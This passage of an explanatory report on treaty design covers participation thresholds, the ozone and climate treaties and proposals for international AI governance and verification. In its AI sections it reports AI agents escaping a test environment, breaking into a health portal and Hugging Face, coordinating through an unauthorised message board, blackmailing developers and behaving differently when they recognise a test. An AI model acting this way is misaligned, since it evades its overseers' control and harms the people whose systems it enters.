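A minimum-participation clause suspends a treaty's duties until enough states have joined. In this game, a clause requiring all 100 countries would give each one a reason to sign only if it believed that a single refusal would end the treaty and leave everyone with 0. But if 99 signed, they could still gain 287 each by going ahead, so the last country would expect them to rewrite the clause. The threat to abandon the treaty is credible only at a threshold of four, where the remaining members would do better to stop if one refused.

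Linking a treaty to trade can attract many more members. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) considers an agreement whose members act against the danger, trade freely with one another and put tariffs on outsiders, who retaliate with their own tariffs.

1. A country that joins loses 7 on the danger itself, as before.
2. If 57 others have joined, joining keeps free trade with those 57 and gives it up with the other 42. The difference of 15 trading partners is worth 7.5, so the country joins.
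3. If only 56 others have joined, the difference is 13 partners, worth 6.5, and the country stays out.

Once 58 countries are members, every remaining country wants to join, and none ends up paying the tariffs. With fewer members, the agreement falls apart. A clause that delays both the treaty obligations and the tariffs until the fifty-eighth ratification prevents the agreement from starting too small, and a country risks nothing by signing early. But if a country's trade with all 99 others were worth less than 7 in total, no threshold would work.

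Barrett and Dannenberg tested the idea on students in Germany, who played for money in groups of five. In some groups, any one player could link trade to contributions to the common good. In others, the link took effect only if three or four players voted for it, and those who voted for it had to contribute. When trade was worth relatively little, all 20 groups under the first rule tried the link, but fewer than half succeeded. Under the second rule, three-quarters of the groups tried it and succeeded. Groups of five students are weak evidence of how 190 governments would behave, but the result supports agreeing on a threshold before imposing restrictions.

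### Where the model's assumptions fail

Real countries differ in size and wealth, and a large, rich one may gain enough from its own action to go ahead alone, as the earlier calculation for the United States showed. Countries also differ in how much they can hurt each other through trade. Eichner and Pethig (2015) modelled two unlike groups of countries and found that threatening outsiders with an embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive. In some cases an embargo would have kept a global agreement together, but the members would not have wanted to impose it. Payments between members could sometimes make the threat credible.

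The game also assumes that the cost of acting is fixed. If the cost fell from 10 to below 3, every country would act without a treaty. Solar and wind power have spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts since 2015, so this could realistically happen for part of the climate problem. A treaty that pays for research may therefore achieve more than one that only divides up the burden.

Some dangers do not shrink steadily as more countries act. If a single badly run laboratory can start a pandemic, a treaty may give 99 careful countries little protection while the hundredth stays out of it.

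Barrett treated states as free to join a treaty or not, but the customary duty to cooperate now slightly limits that freedom. The duty adds to the legal consequences of free riding, though probably not enough to outweigh the economic gain. The game is more useful for checking a draft treaty than for predicting how an actual one will turn out, so the figure of four should not be read as a forecast. Drafters can use the game to ask what a state would gain from staying out and which clause reduces that gain.

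### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1987, 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol to reduce CFC use. It entered into force in January 1989, once at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had joined. The first version required industrial countries only to halve their use by 1999.

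The first was a restriction on trade. From 1990, parties could not import CFCs from states outside the Protocol. Later bans covered CFC exports to those states, as well as products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A state outside the Protocol was exempt if it met the same limits and reported its data. Barrett and Dannenberg cite research showing that, because of the restriction, early ratifications caused other countries to ratify.

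Poorer countries also received more time and money. They had ten extra years to meet the limits, and in 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to pay the added cost of switching to safer chemicals. Rich and poor countries have the same number of seats on its executive committee. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after the agreement on the fund.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can also tighten its rules quickly. They can adjust the limits on a listed substance by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The new limit binds every party after six months, even those that voted against it, without ratification. Only adding a new substance requires an amendment that each state must ratify. Laurens, a researcher at the Geneva Graduate Institute, cites the Protocol as an example of why treaties have to adapt, because scientists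 found that substances other than CFCs also needed control.

Developed countries stopped producing CFCs for most uses by the end of 1995, and the rest of the world by 2010, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. *Lessons for COP30* reports a 98% total reduction in ozone-depleting substances. A 2022 scientific assessment for the UN projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

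Copying these terms will not reproduce this result for every danger. Barrett calculates that the benefits of banning CFCs so far exceeded the costs for each industrial country that each would have wanted a ban even if no other country adopted one. The treaty had to solve the narrower problems of bringing in poorer countries and stopping production from moving to countries that had not joined. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* reports that some researchers regard ozone as a benign problem for Europe, meaning that its governments largely wanted the same thing.

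### Kyoto and Paris

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol gave industrial countries binding targets that would have cut their combined emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels in 2008 to 2012. Developing countries had no targets. The United States signed but never ratified. Canada ratified, fell far behind its target and withdrew in 2012.

The Kyoto Protocol required a country that missed its target to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%. But a country could avoid this penalty by leaving or by refusing a target for the next period. Barrett pointed out within months of the Protocol's adoption that it had no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions to deter free riders. It was also slow to change. Governments agreed on a second round of targets in 2012, but too few ratified the amendment for it to enter into force until 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

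Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target and must submit a new one every five years. It must pursue measures intended to meet its target, but missing the target is not in itself a breach. A committee reviews compliance but has no power to punish. Negotiators considered options on trade measures in an early draft, but the final text contains no link to trade.

Almost every state joined, and the Agreement entered into force in less than a year. In the terms of Barrett's game, a state could now join without acting. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) summarises the UN's latest assessment of the results. Emissions reached 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025. They grew by an average of 0.8% a year after 2016, compared with 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015. If governments fully carry out their new pledges, emissions in 2035 will be 11% to 15% below the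 2025 level, but keeping the overshoot beyond 1.5°C as small as possible would require a 45% cut.

Climate pledges would lead to about 2.6°C of warming this century, and current policies to 2.8°C, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). The estimate for pledges is 0.3°C higher than a year earlier. Harlan's *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (2026) reports that the United States contributed to the worsening outlook by abandoning its pledge.

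The slower growth in emissions is progress, but it is hard to say how much of it Paris caused, because clean energy became much cheaper over the same years. The gap between pledges and the required cuts is better evidence about the treaty's terms. States have promised roughly what they were willing to do anyway, as the theory predicts when states face no consequences for promising little.

### Withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

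The Paris Agreement barred parties from giving notice to leave during its first three years, and it requires a year's notice after that. When President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, the earliest it could do so was 4 November 2020, the day after the next presidential election. President Biden rejoined within months. The three-year bar had expired by the time Trump returned to office, so the second exit required only a year's notice and took effect on 27 January 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports that the United States is also due to leave the underlying 1992 convention in 2027. Only parties to the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president would then have to rejoin both.

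The United States also left the World Health Organization in January 2026. When it joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice if it paid what it owed. It left without paying its recent dues, and nobody could make it pay first.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. All five border Russia. The treaty requires six months' notice of withdrawal, and a state that is at war when the notice expires remains bound until the war ends. That rule stops governments from abandoning the ban once fighting starts, but also gives governments that fear an attack a reason to leave beforehand.

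Longer notice periods would have delayed these exits but not prevented them. Delay is still useful when an election may change the government, or when other parties need time to replace lost money and data. However, cautious governments may refuse to join a treaty that they cannot leave quickly.

### How well treaties work on average

Montreal and Kyoto are only two cases. In 2022, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published a much broader comparison, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

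Researchers searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects statistically, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 gave enough detail for the researchers to combine their results, as Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. The analysis covered 53 treaties. The researchers converted each result to a common scale based on how far it differed from what chance would produce, then compared treaties by subject and design.

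Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. They found no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea or security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was even associated with more child labour. They suggest that some repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, since those governments face few consequences for breaking them.

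Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results. The researchers counted a treaty as having enforcement if a court, committee or other legal authority could impose a specific consequence, such as a financial penalty or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated in small groups tended to do better than those with a hundred or more participants. Effects were largest around the time of signature, smaller at ratification and absent when the treaty entered into force. Poirier thinks the negotiations themselves, and the publicity around them, may change behaviour more than the later legal duties do.

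Barrett and Dannenberg argue that trade treaties work even without formal enforcement because trade takes place between pairs of countries, so each can answer a broken promise by raising tariffs against the country that broke it. But a country can't deny one polluter the benefits of a cleaner atmosphere without denying them to everyone else. This suggests that drafters should look for a benefit that members can withhold from a single state.

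The study's limits matter to anyone who cites it in a negotiation. It covers 53 treaties, a tiny and unrepresentative share of the more than 250,000 in existence. States choose which treaties to join and often write them for problems that are already getting worse, so a poor outcome may reflect the problem rather than the treaty. The study puts outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour on a common scale, which indicates how clear a result is, not how large or important. Finding no measurable effect also does not show that a treaty does nothing. Poirier and Hoffman themselves say the evidence must improve.

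*International Environmental Treaty Enforcement* (2006) quotes two critics of enforcement, the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, who thought that designing treaty sanctions was "largely a waste of time" because states seldom use them. Barrett replies that a credible threat can work without being carried out, so the rarity of sanctions does not show that they are useless. Kyoto is a better example for the critics because it had a formal penalty, which failed.

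Poirier and Hoffman conclude that, outside trade and finance, new treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort. This is reasonable advice for treaties that ask states to give up something valuable, but it goes too far for agreements that ask little of states, such as the one on notifying nuclear accidents, which could save lives if it worked even once.

### A drafting checklist

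Suppose governments want a treaty on laboratories that modify dangerous viruses, like the one in the earlier worked case. The table gives a possible clause for each term and the first sign that the clause is failing.

| Term | Clause for the laboratory treaty | Early sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | List the viruses and types of experiment that the treaty covers | Laboratories redesign their work to fall just outside the list |
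| Reporting | Require notice of an accident within 24 hours of its discovery, and yearly data on each laboratory | Journalists reveal accidents first, or a country with many laboratories never reports one |
| Inspection | Let the treaty's staff choose sites for routine visits, and let any party request an urgent one | Visas and site access arrive late, or no party ever requests an urgent visit |
| Finance | Pay poorer parties the added cost of safe equipment and training | Pledges go unpaid, or approved projects wait for money |
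| Sanctions | Allow sales of specialist equipment and synthetic DNA only to laboratories in states that meet the standards | Parties grant more and more exemptions, especially to large customers |
| Amendment | Let a two-thirds vote update the technical lists for all parties | The lists stay the same while laboratory methods change |
| Entry into force | Require a set number of states that together host most of the covered laboratories | Ratifications stall, and a holdout asks for unrelated favours |
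| Withdrawal | Require a year's notice, written reasons and a final inspection | A party stops sending data or money before it gives notice |

Thresholds should refer to something an outsider can check, such as any infection of a worker with a listed virus, rather than to "serious" accidents. The list will be out of date within a few years, so the amendment clause has to cover it.

Reporting and inspection need to support each other. The Montreal Protocol relies on countries' own data and has no routine inspections. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years although countries were reporting almost no production. Scientists used air monitoring to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted. No monitoring station can detect an unsafe virus laboratory from another country,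 so the laboratory treaty would need inspectors and would have to let them use their powers. Under the chemical weapons ban, any party can demand an inspection of another at short notice, but none has done so since the treaty took effect in 1997, partly because each government worries about being the next target.

The parties should also record accident rates before the treaty takes effect. *How to evaluate a global environmental agreement* (Selin and Selin, 2026) notes that many environmental treaties require parties to evaluate how well the treaty works. Without these figures, such an evaluation would have the same weaknesses as the studies that Hoffman and colleagues had to use.

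Finance and sanctions work best together. Without financial help, a poor country may be unable to comply even if it faces a trade restriction, and without the restriction it has less reason to comply quickly. Drafters should settle both before signature. Victor writes in *Enforcing International Law* that environmental treaties usually set commitments first and leave enforcement for later, and argues that this does not suit global warming. The restriction should also apply equally to any state that fails the standards. Barrett and Dannenberg judge from past disputes that the World Trade Organization would view measures adopted by many countries together more favorably than one country's tariffs.

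A treaty's entry-into-force clause must bring in the states that matter without giving any of them a veto. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named states. It has never entered into force, and nine of those ratifications are now missing, including Russia's, which it withdrew in 2023. The Kyoto Protocol required ratification by industrial countries with 55% of that group's emissions. After the United States refused, the protocol could reach that threshold only if Russia joined. Russia ratified after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. A lower threshold would have given Russia less bargaining power.

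Negotiators will rarely get all eight terms at full strength. They can usually accept modest standards at first, as long as they keep the trade restriction and the power to tighten the standards by vote. The first version of the Montreal Protocol would only have halved the use of CFCs, but in 1990 its parties agreed to phase CFCs out completely.

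## Building agreements on AI

States have written one treaty devoted to AI, and it is not yet in force. Their other agreements are short summit statements and UN resolutions. The resolutions create forums but do not regulate developers.

### The Council of Europe convention

The treaty comes from the Council of Europe (2024), a 46-state organisation that is separate from the European Union and runs the European Court of Human Rights. Parties must keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to retirement. They must also assess and reduce risks, give people a way to challenge harmful decisions, and consider whether to ban particular uses.

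The convention requires more effort from its parties as the probability and severity of harm rise, so a government could cite it in support of strict rules on catastrophic risks. But it does not list any forbidden capabilities. Its parties report to one another on their progress, and it has no court or penalties to enforce compliance.

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a government must "address" the risks but may choose how. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to private companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures" without naming any. A government that did not want to regulate its developers could copy Ukraine's wording and publish voluntary guidelines.

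The exemptions are a bigger problem for catastrophic risks. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although it must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research on unreleased systems, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A lawyer could argue that this condition covers an internal test like the one that reached the Australian health portal, because an agent with open internet access might have found patient records instead of statistics.

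By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it. It needs five ratifications, including three by member states of the Council of Europe, and then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The EU is not a member state, and none of its 27 countries has signed separately, so the three ratifications will probably come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. If the last ratification needed came in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

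The United States signed the treaty in 2024 but has not ratified it, and China has not signed it. Until a signatory decides whether to join, it has only a weak duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

### The UN panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who summarise research for governments but do not recommend policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of states, companies and other groups. Neither body can make binding rules, and both mandates exclude military AI.

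The panel may still have legal effects, because a court could use its reports as evidence of what a state knew or should have known. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the panel has already reported on the Hugging Face break-in, including how OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. A government that received this report would find it hard to argue later that it had no warning.

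More than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states attended the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The next is due in New York in May 2027. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports that participants did not share even a basic approach. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights in their statements, but the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not. Many participants wanted some coordination of rules, but they said little about where states should deal with AI as a threat to peace and security. Only access to the technology seemed likely to produce commitments.

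### The American and Chinese incident channel

During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) reports that officials had already discussed AI during trade talks that month.

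Neither the forum nor the incident channel is a treaty, and the US and Chinese governments describe them differently. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". If the Americans apply the same label to the incident channel, its scope could be too narrow, because an AI agent does not need to be superintelligent to break into a hospital's computers.

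On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not mention this. A week later the two governments had still not said who would staff the channel between them, which incidents they would report, or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

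It is unclear whether the November round took place. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but press reports of their meeting do not mention a separate session of the dialogue or show that the incident channel is working. Trump said afterwards that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

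The meeting's most specific result was an agreement, reported by Bessent, to involve humans in military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview he applied the principle to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", and a strike by a single drone might fall under only the first. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had stated more narrowly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

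Even in this rough form, a channel for alerts is worth having because it could stop a government from retaliating for an accident. An alert from China about an American company's agent would also count as notice under the UN experts' 2021 wording, which would strengthen the American duty to act. But the channel only works if someone answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

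### Calls for binding rules

AI came up in 128 of the 194 national statements at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, up from five four years earlier. On the sidelines, more than 20 countries and the EU signed a declaration led by Finland and Norway. The signatories want governments to exercise binding international oversight of frontier AI instead of letting companies regulate themselves, according to Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*.

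The declaration binds none of these states. It also has limited reach, since the companies with the most advanced models are mostly in countries that want to keep control of their own rules. It may matter more as a list of states that could negotiate together, particularly because the EU can set conditions for selling in its market.

Singapore signed the declaration, and its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further, saying that governments should explore a UN framework convention on AI safeguards and might need a new institution to set common technical standards. He gave the UN's nuclear and telecommunications agencies as examples. He thinks it is too late to halt AI development because of the rivalry between the great powers and the money at stake. Turkey's president also called for a common legal framework.

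Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, wants the countries that host or supply AI development to agree on red lines, or things AI must never be allowed to do. He says that AI which escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers "is AI that is too powerful" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

Companies' own models have already met part of that description. Negotiators who adopted this red line would have to decide whether OpenAI should have withdrawn the models that escaped in July or only repaired the environment they escaped from. The red line would also take effect only after an escape, so treaty drafters would need an additional, earlier trigger, such as a model breaking out in a supervised test of its ability to do so.

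On 23 September, France took the subject to the Security Council, which held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including a loss of human control. France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because it makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. This argument is stronger for biological and chemical weapons, which Resolution 1540 already covers, than for accidents. Because the United States and China can each veto resolutions, the Council is a better place to publicise the danger than to regulate it.

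### The case against global rules

At the same meeting, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On this view, the United States should discuss risks with other governments without giving them power over American companies. It does not need to join a treaty to warn China about an accident, and a permanent body could expand its powers in ways that American voters never approved.

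The Trump administration also fears that America will lose its lead. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent argues that the lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says are already being used in cyberattacks. If he is right, a treaty that slowed American companies while China secretly carried on would make the world less safe, even for countries that asked for the treaty.

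To answer this fear, inspections must make each side confident enough that the other will hold back. Suppose that each of two rivals gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A state that holds back alone gets 0, and one that races alone gets 3. If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 4*p*, while racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. Inspections could raise each side's confidence above that level.

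Now suppose that racing while the other side shows restraint is worth 5. Restraint is then never better than racing, even if each side is certain that the other will show it. Besides inspectors, the agreement would need either a penalty for racing or a benefit that only member states receive.

Nobody knows which set of numbers is closer to the truth. The first set fits governments that say they would accept limits if their rival did, and the second set fits those that expect a decisive military or economic advantage from being first. The American argument is incomplete in either case, because a lead over China does not protect anyone from an accident in a leading American laboratory.

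Developing countries have a different objection, which is that rules on AI safety could protect the companies that are already ahead. Many of these countries have few advanced chips and no frontier developer, and they worry more about being shut out of AI than about restraining it. They have seen a similar arrangement with nuclear technology, where five powers kept their weapons and promised to disarm while other states accepted inspections.

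Balakrishnan accepts part of this criticism, saying that a lasting arrangement must give every state a stake in it. The agreement that sets out the safety duties could also provide access to safe models, help with computing costs, and training for regulators. The Non-Proliferation Treaty includes a comparable bargain on peaceful nuclear energy. The promise of access has to be as specific as the restrictions, or poorer states will have good reason to stay out.

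### What the autonomous weapons talks suggest

The long-running talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons are the best test so far of whether many states can agree on binding rules for AI by consensus. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a legally binding agreement by 2026.

Before the decisive meeting in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to stop machines from killing without human control. Activists said that most countries supported work towards a treaty. After a week of talks in Geneva, the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome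 a significant achievement, but conceded that others might view it less favourably.

The convention has 128 parties. If each independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, they would reach consensus only 28% of the time. Governments do not decide independently, and opposition usually comes from the same few military powers, but the calculation shows why even a widely supported text tends to lose its strongest clauses.

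Supporters of a treaty could leave the consensus forum. Canada did this in the 1990s when it invited willing governments to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel mines, which they signed in 1997. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3.

A majority of states can write a stronger treaty, but they can't make the holdouts join. The United States, Russia and China all remain outside the ban on anti-personnel mines. Many other countries destroyed their stockpiles because of the ban, so a treaty on autonomous weapons could do some good without the main producers. A treaty on frontier AI would do much less without the few states that host developers, because the danger comes from them. If those states negotiate first, they should still offer others a role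 in setting the standards.

### An agency modelled on the IAEA

The best-known institutional proposal is an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). OpenAI's leaders suggested one in May 2023, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the following month that he was favourable to the idea. The model is appealing because the IAEA already sends inspectors into sensitive sites in countries that distrust each other.

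IAEA inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty do not divert enough nuclear material for a bomb. Each state declares its material, and inspectors then measure it, seal containers and install cameras. The agency's benchmarks for that amount are about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. If a state breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council.

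These inspections do not test whether a reactor is safe. The IAEA also publishes safety standards, but most are recommendations, and states can usually choose whether to invite its safety reviewers. An AI agency based on the inspections would look for secret training runs and hidden chips, while one based on the safety work would advise governments on testing and containing models. Anyone proposing an AI agency should specify which job it would do, because governments will resist inspections much more strongly than advice.

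The nuclear system also puts the heaviest inspection duties on states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian facilities to open. An AI agreement would have to reverse this, because the United States and China have the most to inspect. An agency that exempted them would be left inspecting countries that do little frontier development.

AI is harder to track than uranium in some respects. Uranium gives off radiation that instruments can measure, and enriching it takes specialised plants. Anyone with access to a trained model can copy it in minutes, and the same chips can run weather forecasts, video services and weapons software. But the most advanced chips come from a few factories, so inspectors could count them as they leave.

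International agreements can also take years to build. President Eisenhower proposed a nuclear agency in 1953, but it opened in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only in 1970. Even then, inspectors missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq until after the 1991 Gulf War, because they had mainly checked sites that Iraq declared. States later agreed on a protocol that allows wider access, but each government decides whether to accept it. An AI agreement should include access to undeclared sites from the beginning.

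### Certifying jurisdictions

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less intrusive design in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An international body would inspect governments' regulation of AI instead of inspecting every company:

1. Member states agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
2. The international body checks each jurisdiction's laws and enforcement, and certifies those that meet the standards.
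3. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions.
4. They can also stop exports of specialised inputs, such as advanced chips, to those jurisdictions.

The proposal borrows from aviation, shipping and the rules against money laundering. The UN's civil aviation agency audits how governments supervise their airlines, and the United States does its own assessments using the agency's standards. In 2021 American regulators found that Mexico did not meet those standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until Mexico regained its rating in 2023. Mexico therefore had a commercial reason to improve its regulator, and American inspectors did not have to supervise each airline.

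Certification has an advantage over a single global regulator because each country keeps its own laws and officials. It also gives states a benefit that others can withhold. But it depends on how good the checks are. A state might pass a good law and never enforce it, so the certifying body would need to see licences, inspection reports and incidents as well as statutes.

The import ban would be hard to enforce. An engineer might use an uncertified model to improve a car part, and nothing in the finished part would reveal this. Customs officers could at best ask manufacturers for records. A ban on the AI services themselves would be easier to enforce, because regulators can identify who offers a service to the public.

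Chip controls are more practical, but the United States already uses them for another purpose. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the second-tier chips it is still allowed to buy and was trying to build its own. He thinks China is probably many years behind.

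For certification to work, the United States would have to offer China better access to chips in return for meeting the standards. If Chinese officials believe the controls will stay whatever they do, the controls give them no reason to comply. The offer will lose value as Chinese chips improve, so a government that wants to trade access to chips for safety commitments should do so soon.

Trager and colleagues limited the design to civilian AI, which makes it easier for governments to accept. But a state could then move its riskiest training into a military programme. A certified government might at least have to declare that no commercial developer is using a defence exemption to avoid the rules.

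### What inspectors could verify

Both designs depend on what outsiders can check. Computing hardware is the most promising thing to check first, because chips are physical objects and large training runs use many of them.

The EU's threshold for systemic risk is a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, though a large run might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a run at the threshold would need about 290,000 chip-days, or 2,900 chips for 100 days. The chips would draw about 4 megawatts, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. A data centre of that size would not stand out in satellite images. A run 100 times larger would need 290,000 chips and about 400 megawatts over the same period, which would be hard to hide.

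Satellites and electricity records can help find the largest AI data centres, but a treaty that also covers smaller ones would need a register of chips and on-site inspections as well. As chips improve, fewer are needed for the same work, so drafters should state the limit in total computing capacity rather than the number of chips.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training, and that the developer keep enough information to show how each saved version led to the next. Inspectors could then retrieve records from some chips and check them against the developer's account, for instance by repeating parts of the training. If a developer had falsified 5% of the training segments, repeating 60 chosen at random would expose at least one false segment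 about 95% of the time.

That figure assumes inspectors have the complete record and can detect every falsified segment they rerun. It does not cover chips they have not found. Developers will also object to showing inspectors their most valuable models, so the checks would have to take place on secure equipment that both sides trust.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent approaches to verification, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and protected channels for whistleblowers. They concluded that states could eventually combine these to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that engineers had yet to build or thoroughly test many of the tools. Inspectors could not yet fully verify compliance with a treaty that relied on all six.

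| Commitment | What outsiders could check | What they cannot yet check reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Register large groups of chips | Sales records, electricity use, numbers at declared sites | Smuggled chips, or small sites working together |
| Limit the size of training runs | Records from declared sites, with samples repeated | Secret runs, and dangerous abilities reached with less computing |
| Test models before release | That a model took the agreed tests, and that the company released the same version | That the model has no dangerous ability the tests missed |
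| Report incidents | Company logs, staff interviews, complaints from victims | Intrusions that nobody has noticed |
| Keep humans in charge of weapons | Military rules, training and exercises | Software that removes the operator after inspectors leave |

Inspectors can verify a commitment to carry out specified tests, but not a promise that a model is safe. The model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and a better prompt may reveal an ability that earlier testers missed. The human-control understanding from Shenzhen is even harder to verify, because a weapon with a human operator can look exactly like one that works alone.

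As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to build an AI system of a given ability. The parties to an agreement that limits the computing power used in training will therefore need to be able to lower that limit by vote.

### A worked case: an incident agreement

An agreement on AI incidents would be a sensible next step for the United States and China, since it would require little of either side and could begin without inspectors. The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on accidental nuclear war is a precedent. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. The short text worked because both governments could recognise the event it described.

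Suppose that officials want to turn the AI channel into a written agreement of this kind. They would have to settle five matters.

1. **What to report.** "Serious incident" leaves each side to judge. A better trigger is any case in which an AI system enters a computer system in the other country without permission, or continues to operate after its developer has tried to stop it.
2. **Who must report.** Developers would report to officials under national law, and the governments would then notify each other.
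3. **How quickly.** The company could have 24 hours from discovery, and the government another 24. Under a similar arrangement with Australia, the United States would have given notice of the portal intrusion about four weeks earlier than OpenAI did.
4. **What a notice means.** The text should say that giving notice does not admit a breach of international law. Otherwise government lawyers will delay it.
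5. **What happens next.** The receiving state could ask for technical records, and both sides could agree to consult before retaliating unless an attack is still causing harm.

The trigger would catch some trivial intrusions, which is acceptable in the first year because officials need practice with small cases before they handle a dangerous one. They could review the threshold annually and hold unannounced drills to check that both ends of the channel are staffed.

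Spying is the hardest part to handle. Neither government will report its own intelligence operations, and either could describe a deliberate intrusion as an accident. The agreement could exclude state operations, but then the victim could infer nothing about who was responsible from the absence of a notice. It could instead forbid false notices and let the victim compare the technical records with its own. A government caught lying would find it much harder to get its later warnings believed, even true ones.

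## Binding provinces, states and cities

An incident agreement between the United States and China would depend on reports from American AI developers. In December 2026 a California law required those reports, but no federal statute did. Similar laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect in January 2027. If California repealed its law, the federal government might be unable to keep its promise to China, and the United States would still be in breach of the agreement.

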